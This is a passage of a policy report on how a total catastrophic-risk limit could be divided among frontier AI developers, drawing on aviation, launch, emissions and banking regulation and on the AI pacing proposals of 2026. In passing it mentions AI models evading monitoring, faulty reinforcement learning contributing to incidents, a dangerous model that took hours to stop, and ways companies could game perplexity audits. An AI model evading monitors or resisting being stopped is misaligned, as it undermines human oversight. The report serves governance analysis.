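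In an invented example, two plants each have a 10-in-a-million chance of a major accident per year, and a regulator wants to cut the total from 20 in a million to 10. Each one-in-a-million reduction costs $1 million at the first plant and $10 million at the second. Limiting each plant to 5 in a million would cost $55 million in total. Limiting the first to 1 and the second to 9 would achieve the same total risk for $19 million. But people near the second plant would face more risk than under equal limits, which is why the limit on individual risk has to stay. The regulator would also need to know the real costs, which each company would have a reason to exaggerate.

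A limit for each plant can still help control a total. According to TU Delft's account of the Dutch rule, local limits are necessary for achieving the national one. But the local limit has to be derived from the national limit and the number of plants. When 1,000 plants become 2,000, C has to halve, and every plant that was exactly at its limit is now over it without having changed anything.

This is awkward in practice because, as the HSE notes, refusing permission for something new is relatively cheap, while altering what already exists is expensive. A regulator that expects growth could instead divide the national limit by 2,000 from the start. The first 1,000 plants would then leave half of it unused, at some cost to their owners, but the next 1,000 could open without anyone having to rebuild.

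## How aviation divides a safety target

Aviation regulators have often started with a target accident rate for flying as a whole and given each type of cause a share. Most plant regulators instead set a limit for each site and accept whatever total results. The aviation target is still a rate per flight hour, so more flying means more accidents unless someone lowers the rate.

### One in a billion

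The best-known share is the limit of one in a billion per flight hour on the chance of a failure that would destroy an aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, traces this limit to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They reasoned that all system failures together should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

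At first they applied that figure to the sum of the risks. But checking the sum meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft, which they found onerous and rather impractical. They instead assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as losing all control over pitch, whichever broken parts cause it. Engineers add up the probabilities of all the combinations of faults that could cause it, and the sum has to meet the limit. Less serious conditions have looser limits:

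| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

### When an aircraft has more than 100 failure conditions

The figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions was an assumption, and modern aircraft have many more systems than Concorde. If an aircraft had 200 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, their total risk would be twice what the British regulators intended. With 1,000, its systems alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, the rate the regulators had attributed to all causes together. The FAA also accepts a calculated probability up to three times the limit, because the probability only has to be "on the order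 of" one in a billion.

The FAA has not recalculated the share. It states that its probability values are not goals for the accident rate, and it keeps them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. One in a billion is a design standard that no longer guarantees any particular total risk. That is defensible as long as the accident record stays good, but a new industry would have no such record.

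The FAA also has rules that don't depend on the number of failure conditions. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions such as a failure that is physically implausible. Engineers must look for shared causes that could defeat several backups at once, such as a burst tyre, a fire or the same design error in each. They must also review the assessments of all the systems together to check that the aircraft as a whole meets the requirements.

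In August 2024, the FAA added limits on hidden faults. Suppose a backup part fails unnoticed four times per million hours, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. The chance that it is already broken when needed can reach 4 in 1,000. If the main part fails once in 10 million hours, the aircraft loses both about 4 times in 10 billion hours, which is within the one-in-a-billion limit. The design still breaks the rule, because the FAA caps the chance of the hidden fault at 1 in 1,000. Checking the part every 250 hours would meet that cap.

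### Keeping aircraft apart

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has a target of no more than 5 fatal accidents from mid-air collisions per billion flight hours for each dimension of separation: vertical, sideways and along the route. The vertical target shows how regulators can divide such a small number and check whether it is met.

From 1960, aircraft flying above 29,000 feet generally had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically, because pressure altimeters become less accurate with height. After the fuel shortages of the 1970s, several governments studied whether 1,000 feet would be safe. ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012) describes how they chose a safety target. The main approach was to project past accident rates forward to about 2000, allow for some improvement, and assign a share of the resulting rate to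 vertical collisions. Another was to calculate how many years a target implied between collisions, and adjust the target until that interval seemed acceptable.

The results ranged from 1 to 10 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, and the governments agreed on 2.5. ICAO counts a collision as two accidents, one for each aircraft. The target therefore allows one collision every 80 years in an airspace with 10 million flight hours a year, and one every 20 years in an airspace with 40 million.

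That target covered only technical errors in keeping height. It left out mistaken instructions from controllers, pilots who flew at the wrong level, turbulence and emergency descents. In March 1997, the North Atlantic became the first region to adopt the smaller gap. Its planners decided that operational errors deserved at least as much attention as technical ones, and added an overall limit of 5 in a billion for vertical collisions from any cause. Technical errors therefore have half of the vertical allowance, but ICAO had set their limit before the planners chose the overall one.

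Nobody could check these targets by counting collisions, because showing with 95% confidence that technical errors cause fewer than 2.5 accidents per billion hours would take about 1.2 billion flight hours without such an accident. Regulators instead measure height errors, which are common, and use a model to calculate how often these would make aircraft collide. Suppose each aircraft passes directly above or below another once an hour (an invented figure). The chance that height errors make the two collide must then be at most 2.5 in a billion per pass. If twice as many aircraft used the same airspace, each would pass others twice as often, and the permitted chance per pass would halve.

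Height measurements have to come from outside the normal control system, because a faulty altimeter gives the same wrong height to the pilot and, through the aircraft's transponder, to the controller. Ground stations and GPS equipment can measure the true height. An aircraft 300 feet or more from its assigned height counts as non-compliant.

Monitoring agencies then publish estimates of the risk. For 2023, the Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2024) put technical risk at 0.101 and operational risk at 1.41 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. Together they equal about 30% of the overall limit. Operational errors make up 93% of that risk, so the original target would have left out nearly all of it. The agency also briefly assessed how well people report safety problems, which matters because an operational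 error that nobody reports may never enter the estimate.

### Allowing for traffic growth

EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001), known as ESARR 4, allows European air traffic management to contribute directly to at most 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours. This limit covers the whole system, so it must be divided before it can be applied to a single hazard. EUROCONTROL's *Explanatory Material on ESARR 4 Requirements* suggests dividing it by phase of flight, by type of accident or service, or by an assumed maximum number of hazards. The system's designer chooses the method, subject to the regulator's approval.

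The limit began as a goal that the yearly number of such accidents should not rise as traffic grew. EUROCONTROL's *A Method for States to Determine National ATM Safety Minima* (2004) shows how a country could turn this goal into a rate by dividing its past yearly number of accidents by the flight hours it expects in 2015.

Take an invented country with 2.5 million flight hours in 2003 and one such accident every 20 years, or 2 per 100 million hours. Eurocontrol's three growth forecasts would give it these limits:

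| Yearly traffic growth | Flight hours in 2015 | Limit per 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3.36 million | 1.49 |
| 3.6% | 3.82 million | 1.31 |
| 4.7% | 4.34 million | 1.15 |

Eurocontrol suggests that a country without its own forecast use the highest one, which is the cautious choice. If the country planned for 2.5% growth and got 4.7%, it could meet its limit in 2015 and still have 29% more accidents than before.

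The method also lets a country use the European figure of 1.55 even if its own calculation gives a stricter limit. If the invented country did this, it could have a third more accidents in 2015 under the highest forecast. Eurocontrol notes that some countries consider this incompatible with the original goal and would keep their own stricter figure.

A country that has never had an accident linked to air traffic management can't calculate a rate from its own record. It can borrow the European rate, or take its total accident rate and assume that air traffic management contributed to 2% of those accidents. ESARR 4 set no number for incidents less serious than accidents, because Europe as a whole lacked reliable data on them, and left national authorities to develop one.

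Eurocontrol counts a collision between two aircraft as one accident, while ICAO counts it as two, so their targets can't be compared directly. ICAO's targets for the three dimensions are 5 in a billion each, or 15 in a billion in total. In Eurocontrol's units that total is 7.5 in a billion, which leaves about half of Eurocontrol's limit of 15.5 in a billion for runway collisions and other accidents.

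### One combined limit for rocket launches

The rocket-launch limits mentioned earlier apply to the expected number of people killed or seriously injured per launch. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2014) proposed adding the three hazards together, and the final rule of the same name (2016) replaced the limit of 30 in a million for each hazard with a combined limit of 100 in a million (1 in 10,000).

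Three invented launches show what this changed, with all the risks in expected casualties per million launches:

| Launch | Debris | Gas | Blast | Total | Three separate limits | Combined limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | Allowed | Allowed |
| B | 60 | 5 | 5 | 70 | Forbidden | Allowed |
| C | 90 | 20 | 10 | 120 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Under the separate limits, the FAA would have allowed launch A and forbidden launch B, although B was safer overall. An operator can now accept more risk from debris if the risk from gas and blast is low.

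The separate limits also caused practical problems. In November 2015, less than 60 days before a planned launch, SpaceX asked for permission to exceed the debris limit. FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* granted the request with a condition on the sum of all three hazards, so the agency was already judging that launch by its total risk.

Even the combined limit doesn't cover everyone. FAA's *Waivers of Ship Protection Probability of Impact Requirement* (2016) explains that the old collective limit excluded people on ships. The rules instead limited the probability that debris would hit a vessel. A limit on each launch also doesn't cap the total yearly risk, and the same is true of a limit on each AI release.

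### The Boeing 737 MAX

A budget for failures depends on classifying each failure correctly. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS received false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as a major failure condition, not a catastrophic one, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. US accident investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor fault itself, which also set off several other alarms and made the problem harder to recognise.

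That assumption about pilots affected both the probability limit and the design rules. A major condition may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures doesn't apply to it. If a fault occurred that often and always destroyed the aircraft, that fault alone would cause 100 times as many accidents as the British regulators had allowed for all aircraft systems together.

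In 2020 Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA asks manufacturers to consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and to consider what happens if the crew doesn't respond as expected. However, the FAA still considers numerical estimates of crew error infeasible. If pilots can recognise the warning and the response doesn't overload them, manufacturers may assume in their analysis that the response succeeds. The calculation then gives human error a probability of zero, so its accuracy depends on the tests behind that judgement.

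Frontier AI developers make similar assumptions when they count on staff to stop a dangerous model quickly. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop one in September 2026.

### How far frontier AI meets the same conditions

Aviation regulators can divide a total risk target among an aircraft's systems partly because one authority approves the whole aircraft. It can refuse certification if the manufacturer doesn't bring every system within its limit. No authority has set a total for frontier AI or could hold every developer to one. Aviation also offers little guidance on how competitors should share a total. The FAA divides risk among the systems of one aircraft, and it doesn't reduce Boeing's or Airbus's allowance when the other sells more aircraft.

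Aviation can use the flight hour as a common unit for most of its risks. For AI, hours of use could be the unit for attacks carried out with a released model, but not for accidents during training, when a model has few or no users. Severity is even harder to compare, because the number of people on board roughly limits the deaths in most air accidents, while AI catastrophes could range from 1,000 deaths to extinction. An AI regulator could handle this range by setting a separate total for each severity, so the lack of a common unit is the easiest gap to close.

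The lack of **accident data** is more serious. The British regulators could start from a known accident rate and estimate how much of it came from aircraft systems. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of the kind a total limit would cover, so AI regulators have neither figure. At a workshop during the AI Action Summit, representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries discussed this problem with AI developers and officials. According to the OECD's account, some participants thought aviation-style limits would be hard to set for AI because the systems are new, keep changing and have many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss such limits.

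The reply shows that a regulator can choose a limit without a long accident record, but not that anyone could divide the limit sensibly or check it. Nuclear engineers could at least use failure records for pumps, valves and pipes from other industries, and a reactor's design changes little over decades.

AI developers have many small events to study, because people use their models on a scale that would reveal even rare failures of safeguards, much as monitoring stations reveal height errors in aircraft. But developers have no equivalent of aviation's collision model to turn a rate of small failures into a probability of catastrophe. Such a model would also be less reliable for AI, because attackers, unlike altimeters, adapt.

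Aviation's method also depends on parts that engineers can test separately. A developer can measure how often a monitoring system misses a dangerous request or how long a shutdown takes, but a model's abilities don't come from components with known failure rates. Aviation has a similar problem with software. The FAA acknowledges that testing every state of a complex, integrated system may be impossible. Instead, it accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process for specifying, building and checking the system, with more rigour where failure would do more harm. Eurocontrol likewise accepts that numerical proof may not be feasible for software, procedures and people. Most of the risk from frontier AI comes from these sources, so a regulator that copied aviation faithfully would use probabilities for only a small part of that risk.

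Certified aircraft also have a stable design. When a manufacturer modifies the design, it must at least check whether the existing safety assessment still applies. An AI developer may change its model or safeguards many times a year, and each change can invalidate earlier tests. An AI regulator could require the same check after every update without first agreeing on a total risk target or assigning any probabilities.

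## Dividing a total among AI developers

An AI regulator would have to divide a safety target among competing developers, whereas aviation regulators divide one among the systems of a single aircraft. In the invented case, each of the five developers adds a 0.4% yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people, for a total of 2%. Meeting the 0.1% limit on the total requires cutting the risk by 95%, and the developers will disagree about who should make most of the cut.

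### Equal shares

If the five developers get equal shares, each may add 0.02% of risk a year. A developer that makes four releases can give each one 0.005%, a twentieth of the risk it accepts now. A yearly limit for each developer works better than a limit on each release, because the developer can then make one release at 0.02% instead of four at 0.005%, and a fifth release doesn't raise the total.

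Small developers gain most from this rule, because a company with 2% of the customers gets the same allowance as one with half of them. A company can also increase its allowance by splitting. If one of the five splits into two legally separate developers, each of the six gets about 0.0167%. The two halves together get about 0.033%, two-thirds more than the original company had, and the other four each lose a sixth of their allowance. A regulator would have to treat companies under common ownership as one developer, and decide how to treat companies that only share investors or license each other's models.

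### Shares by use, computing power or public benefit

A regulator could instead give larger allowances to developers that do more. The figures for the five developers here are invented, and the last four columns show each one's yearly limit:

| Developer | Share of use | Share of computing power | Equal shares | By use | By computing power | By public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
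| B | 25% | 30% | 0.02% | 0.025% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| C | 15% | 15% | 0.02% | 0.015% | 0.015% | 0.01% |
| D | 8% | 20% | 0.02% | 0.008% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| E | 2% | 5% | 0.02% | 0.002% | 0.005% | 0.04% |

Dividing the total by use permits the same risk for every hour that people use the models. If they use them for 20 billion hours a year, that risk is one in 20 trillion per hour. This treats customers of different companies equally but favors the market leader. Developer A has to cut its risk from 0.4% to 0.05%, while developer E has to cut its risk from 0.4% to 0.002%. A company can get a bigger allowance by giving its model away or by having copies of the model talk to each other. Basing the shares on use in a past base year prevents this afterward, but companies that expect such a rule will try to gain users before the base year.

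**Computing power.** Computing power is easier to measure than risk. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. On the proposal's website, they concede that their basic auditing method could not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. By comparison, the optimist's and pessimist's estimates in the pathogen example differed by a factor of about 140.

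Dividing the total by computing power rewards whoever buys the most chips, and even an accurate chip count doesn't accurately measure danger. A developer that learns to train an equally dangerous model with half as many chips, and sells the rest, would lose allowance without becoming any safer. If the regulator counts only some kinds of work, companies will relabel their work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition of capability-improving research that holds up against such relabeling. They would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress, and they note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does.

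**Public benefit.** The last column divides the limit according to what the public would lose if each developer stopped. Suppose this is $10 billion a year each for A and B, $5 billion each for C and D, and $20 billion for E, whose models do medical research that no rival's can do. Customers of A could mostly switch to B, so the public would lose less if A stopped than A's size suggests. E gets the largest allowance under this rule, though it gets the smallest under division by use. The rule gives companies a good incentive to do something new instead of copying a rival. But it also leaves the most room for lobbying, because the regulator would have to rely on forecasts of benefits that each company has a strong reason to inflate, and to put a value on things such as a faster cure.

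### First come, first served

Under this rule, the regulator approves releases in order until they use up the year's 0.1%. At the present risk, the first release of January uses all of it and the other nineteen wait. If developers cut the risk of each release to 0.02%, the regulator can approve five. The rule is easy to calculate and needs no formula for shares, but it gives developers an incentive to test less so that they finish before their rivals. They could also reserve allowance for models that they might never release. The International Telecommunication Union, which largely assigns satellite orbits in order of application, had this problem when countries and companies applied for places for "paper satellites" that they had no firm plans to build.

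### Least-cost division

A regulator that cares only about the total would let whoever can reduce risk most cheaply do most of the reducing. If r is a developer's remaining risk and c(r) is the yearly cost of getting down to it, the problem for two developers is to minimise

c_A(r_A) + c_B(r_B), while r_A + r_B stays at the limit

The cheapest way to divide a total risk between developers A and B is the one where removing one more small unit of risk would cost each of them the same. If it would cost A less, A could remove one more unit and B one fewer, which would save money and leave the total unchanged.

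Two of the five developers, A and B, each start at a risk of 0.4%. Together they may keep 0.04%, which is 0.02% each if they split it equally. Each halving of risk costs A $10 million a year and B $30 million (also invented figures). Getting from 0.4% to 0.02% takes about 4.3 halvings, so an equal split costs A about $43 million a year and B about $130 million.

At that point, A could remove another 0.001 percentage points for about $0.7 million, while B would save $2.1 million by removing 0.001 points less. Moving allowance from A to B therefore saves money until the two costs meet, at about $1.4 million per 0.001 points. When every halving costs the same, this happens where the allowances are in proportion to the cost of a halving:

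| | A's limit | B's limit | A's cost | B's cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.02% | 0.02% | $43 million | $130 million | $173 million |
| Least cost | 0.01% | 0.03% | $53 million | $112 million | $165 million |

Least-cost division saves only about 4% here, even though B's costs are three times A's. In the earlier example of two plants, it saved almost two-thirds because each plant could keep removing risk at a constant cost per unit. Here each further unit costs more than the last, so A soon runs out of cheap reductions. Nobody knows which pattern frontier AI follows, so the saving over equal shares could be large or too small to justify the effort.

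Compared with equal shares, the least-cost division saves B money and makes A pay more, because A is better at safety. This gives A less reason to look for cheaper safeguards and gives each company a reason to exaggerate its costs. If B tells the regulator that halving its risk costs $50 million, B's limit rises to 0.033% and it saves almost $5 million. A's limit falls to 0.0067%, which costs A almost $6 million more.

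### Permits and auctions

Tradable permits let a regulator reach the least-cost division without asking developers for their costs. The regulator divides the total into permits, such as 100 permits of 0.001 points each, and each developer must hold enough to cover its risk. If A and B start with 20 each, B can buy 10 from A for about $14 million. A spends $10 million to halve its risk again and comes out $4 million ahead, while B comes out $3 million ahead. This trade produces the least-cost division, and it gives A a reason to find cheaper safeguards, since A can sell the permits it saves.

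If the regulator initially gives the permits away, the companies get their value. If it auctions them at the price that A and B reached, the public would receive about $58 million for those two companies' 40 permits. Developers would have to pay even if they never cause harm, which favours companies with rich investors. All 100 permits would cost about $144 million at that price. The price would rise as one company bought them up, but a large developer might still pay it to keep four rivals off the market. The regulator could cap the number of permits one company may hold, but this would lose some of the saving from trade.

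Pollution regulators have used such permits for decades. In 1990 the US Congress capped power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Stations needed a permit for every ton they emitted. This rule applied to about 110 of the dirtiest stations from 1995 and to nearly all the others from 2000. Most stations got their permits free, based on how much fuel they had burned in the 1980s. Emissions fell below the final cap in 2007, three years before it took full effect. The European Union began trading permits for carbon dioxide in 2005. Governments gave away too many, partly because they relied on companies' forecasts of their own emissions. When measured emissions turned out in 2006 to be lower than forecast, the price of permits more than halved within weeks, and by the end of 2007 it was close to zero. Some electricity companies also charged customers for the value of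 permits that the companies had received free.

### Why trading suits smoke better than catastrophes

American power stations must monitor their sulphur dioxide emissions. At the end of the year, the regulator compares the tons emitted with the permits held and fines any company with too few permits. No instrument measures a 0.02% annual chance of catastrophe. A developer at 0.2%, ten times its equal share, would still avoid catastrophe in 998 years out of 1,000, on average. Showing with 95% confidence that a developer's annual risk is below 0.02% would take about 15,000 years without a catastrophe.

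Permits would therefore have to cover *estimated* risk, and trade makes errors in the estimates more harmful. Suppose A believes that its risk is 0.01% when it is really 0.03%. It thinks it has ten spare permits and sells them to B, which uses them to go from 0.02% to 0.03%. An honest, careful estimate would have made A a buyer instead. The two companies' real total rises from 0.05% to 0.06%, while their recorded total is 0.04%, exactly the limit. Companies that most underestimate their risk are among the most likely to have permits for sale.

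Penalties also work differently for catastrophic risk than for emissions. A power station that emits too much can pay a fine and emit less the next year. A developer whose model kills 1,000 people can't make up for the deaths by holding extra permits, and it may be bankrupt before anyone can fine it. The regulator would therefore have to punish developers for bad estimates before any harm occurs, which would mean proving in court that a probability is wrong.

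A ton of sulphur dioxide from one power station does roughly as much harm as a ton from another, though location matters. Units of catastrophic risk are less interchangeable. A 0.01% chance of killing 1,000 people is not equivalent to a 0.01% chance of extinction, so each severity would need its own permits. Even among risks of the same severity, moving risk from one company to another can change the chance of several catastrophes happening at once if the companies' models share a flaw.

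These objections are much weaker for something measurable, such as computing power. A regulator could cap the total computing power that developers use for capability research and let them trade permits for it. That market could run much like the one for sulphur dioxide, but it would control risk only as well as computing power predicts risk.

### How regulators charge banks for shared risk

Bank regulators face a danger more like that of AI, because it is rare, severe, and dependent on how companies affect each other. One bank's failure can bring down others, so the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, has the most important banks hold extra capital to absorb losses. It scores each bank on its size, its connections to other banks, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity, and its activity across borders. The score in each of these five categories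 is the bank's share of the total for a group of large banks. A bank whose five scores average 3% must hold extra capital equal to 1.5% of its assets, weighted by their riskiness.

With this method, regulators can charge companies for their part in a shared danger without estimating the probability of a crisis. But if every bank doubled in size, every score would stay the same, so the scores divide responsibility without limiting the total risk. A regulator that copied the method for AI would have to compare each developer with a fixed limit instead of with the rest of the industry. It would also have to test developers at unpredictable times. Some banks have reduced the activities that raise their scores just before the end of the year, when the Committee's data were taken, and expanded them again in January.

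Economists have developed more exact measures, such as the marginal expected shortfall, which is a bank's average loss on the worst days for the whole market (the worst 5%, for example). The banks' losses add up to the whole system's average loss on those days. Calculating them requires years of daily share prices, and there is no equivalent data for AI catastrophes.

Another measure, the Shapley value, can use estimates instead of market data. It averages the risk each developer adds over every order in which the developers could have released their models. In the earlier example of two models that help with different steps of the same attack, whichever came first added 0.2 percentage points and the other added 0.4. The average gives each developer 0.3, and the two shares still add up to the correct 0.6. If the models are perfect substitutes that together add 0.1 points, each developer gets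 0.05. Because the measure averages over every order, a developer can't lower its figure by releasing first. However, it requires a risk estimate for every combination of developers, which means 31 estimates for five developers, and someone who can see all their models to make them.

### Proposals for AI to December 2026

No published proposal appears to set a total probability of catastrophe for all AI developers and divide it among them. Campos and colleagues include a societal risk tolerance but give no rule for dividing it. The main proposals of 2026 set the same risk ceiling for each company, or common rules for how each company manages its own risk.

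Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

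Their preferred measure is perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 2 is like guessing between two equally likely options, and its natural logarithm is about 0.69. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea a week earlier. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects major new abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

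This is a ceiling for each model. In the invented case, all twenty releases could stay below it and their risks could still add up to 2%. A strict enough ceiling could bring the risk from each release down to 0.005%, but the total would rise again if developers released more models.

Companies would also have to measure perplexity the same way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split each word into more pieces, or tokens, than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log-loss of 910. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average losses per token are 0.91 and 0.70, and only the second is near the limit. Several people at OpenAI replied that this is easy to adjust for. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*,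 agree that a third party could test every company's models on the same data.

They worry more about cheating. A model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. They also expect companies to keep improving their training methods while the limit holds, and then to advance suddenly if somebody relaxes or breaks it. They still favour the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a weak standard could be improved later.

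Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. One of three drawbacks Kaplan sees in a limit based on perplexity alone is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss (the logarithm of perplexity) but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's scale of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

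The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a company could easily worsen its measured loss without making the model less able. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where Kaplan thinks models are more likely to develop unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants attention paid to AI's share of the work of building new models.

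Kaplan's extra measures would make the ceiling harder to evade, and they more closely reflect what makes a model dangerous. But the ceiling still wouldn't be a share of a total, because Kaplan describes a system in which each company adopts the same limits.

**Caps on research.** Larsen and Dean propose that each company spend no more than a fixed percentage of its computing power on making models more capable. Their example company spends 64% on this. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the start of rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. The percentage is the same for every company, so a company that doubles its computing power can double the amount it uses for this research. To cap the total, a regulator would have to set a fixed amount of computing power for this research and divide it among the companies.

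A related idea is a lag, under which companies may use only models that are some months old for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as similar to lags or slightly better, and a combination of the two as best if politics allowed it. A lag is the same for every company, so there is no total to divide among them.

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 the White House published a voluntary agreement signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. President Trump called it an accord on "super intelligence". Its title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Its four parts are internal controls, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor, and an independent board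 committee to oversee the work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

Under the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI, each company commits only to managing its own models. The agreement sets no limit on the companies' combined risk that could be divided among them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the agreement as a path to self-regulation but says it leaves questions open. The agreement could still help a later regulator, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the risks in auditors' reports would be easier to add up if the reports followed one standard.

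The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. A speed limit restrains the growth of risk but does not set a total for developers to divide. Dario Amodei's principles for legislation, listed in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also include a speed limit, along with risk assessments, audits and evaluators with the same access as employees.

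The evaluators may matter more for a total than the speed limits do, because a government with staff inside every developer could compare their risks on one scale. No company can do that for its rivals.

### Alternatives to a budget

**Uniform safeguards.** A regulator could require the same safeguards of every developer and set no total. One argument for this is that an inspector can check whether a monitoring system is running but can't check a probability. Another is that no company would lose customers for being the only careful one. The approach also has political support. By mid-July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each called for independent testing before release and for a single body to set standards and restrict dangerous models, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's Amodei went furthest and wanted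 a federal agency that could block a release.

In the invented case, safeguards that removed 95% of the risk from every release would bring the total to exactly 0.1%. If the number of releases then doubled, the total would rise to 0.2%, even if every developer complied fully. The regulator could tighten the requirements as the industry grows, but it would need at least a rough estimate of the total to know when to do so.

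**Liability and insurance.** Under this approach, each developer pays for the harm it causes and must insure against it. No one has to divide the total among developers, because each company reduces its risk as long as doing so costs less than it saves in premiums, and companies know their own costs best. If a life is valued at $10 million, an event that kills 1,000 people costs $10 billion, so a fair premium for each hypothetical release would be at least $10 million. A developer that halved its risk would save half the premium.

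The premium is only as accurate as the risk estimate behind it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that a market could work until somebody can price risks that are hard to measure and have little history. Lorica also asks how a court would separate a fault in a model from a mistake by the company that used it. An insurer that covered all twenty releases would need $10 billion for one catastrophe but $200 billion if a shared flaw caused twenty, and no payment can compensate anyone for extinction.

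American nuclear law partly addresses the problem of size. Each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all operators must contribute, up to a combined total of about $16 billion. Every operator then has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their reactors. A similar pool would give AI developers a financial reason to care about the total risk without assigning each a share of it, but it would only cover harms small enough for the surviving developers to pay for.

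If a single joint project did all frontier development, it would have no competitors to share the limit with or race against. OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a version of this idea, a promise to stop competing with and start helping a careful project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. A joint project would also have good reason to move at the slower common pace that sharply cuts the risk in Gan's model.

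Merging does not make any single model safer, though. A joint project that made four releases a year at the present risk would add 0.4%, still four times the limit. To meet the limit, it could release only one model a year. A flaw in its model would also reach every user, and they would have no rival's model to switch to. OpenAI now argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A government that created a joint project would need another way to stop the people running it from becoming too powerful.

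## New entrants and open-weight models under a fixed total

In the invented case, splitting the 0.1% total limit equally allows each of five developers a 0.02% yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. That is enough for four releases at 0.005% each. If five more developers enter the market and release as often, the limit for each release halves to 0.0025%. The original five would have to halve their risk again even though they had changed nothing.

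Anyone can download the trained parameters (weights) of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them once they are released. Each model may therefore keep using up part of the fixed total of risk for years.

### Making room for a new developer

A regulator can make room for five entrants in four ways, each of which puts the cost on different people:

| Option | Effect on the shares | Who bears the cost |
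|---|---|---|
| Shrink every share | Each developer's limit falls from 0.02% to 0.01% | Existing developers and their customers |
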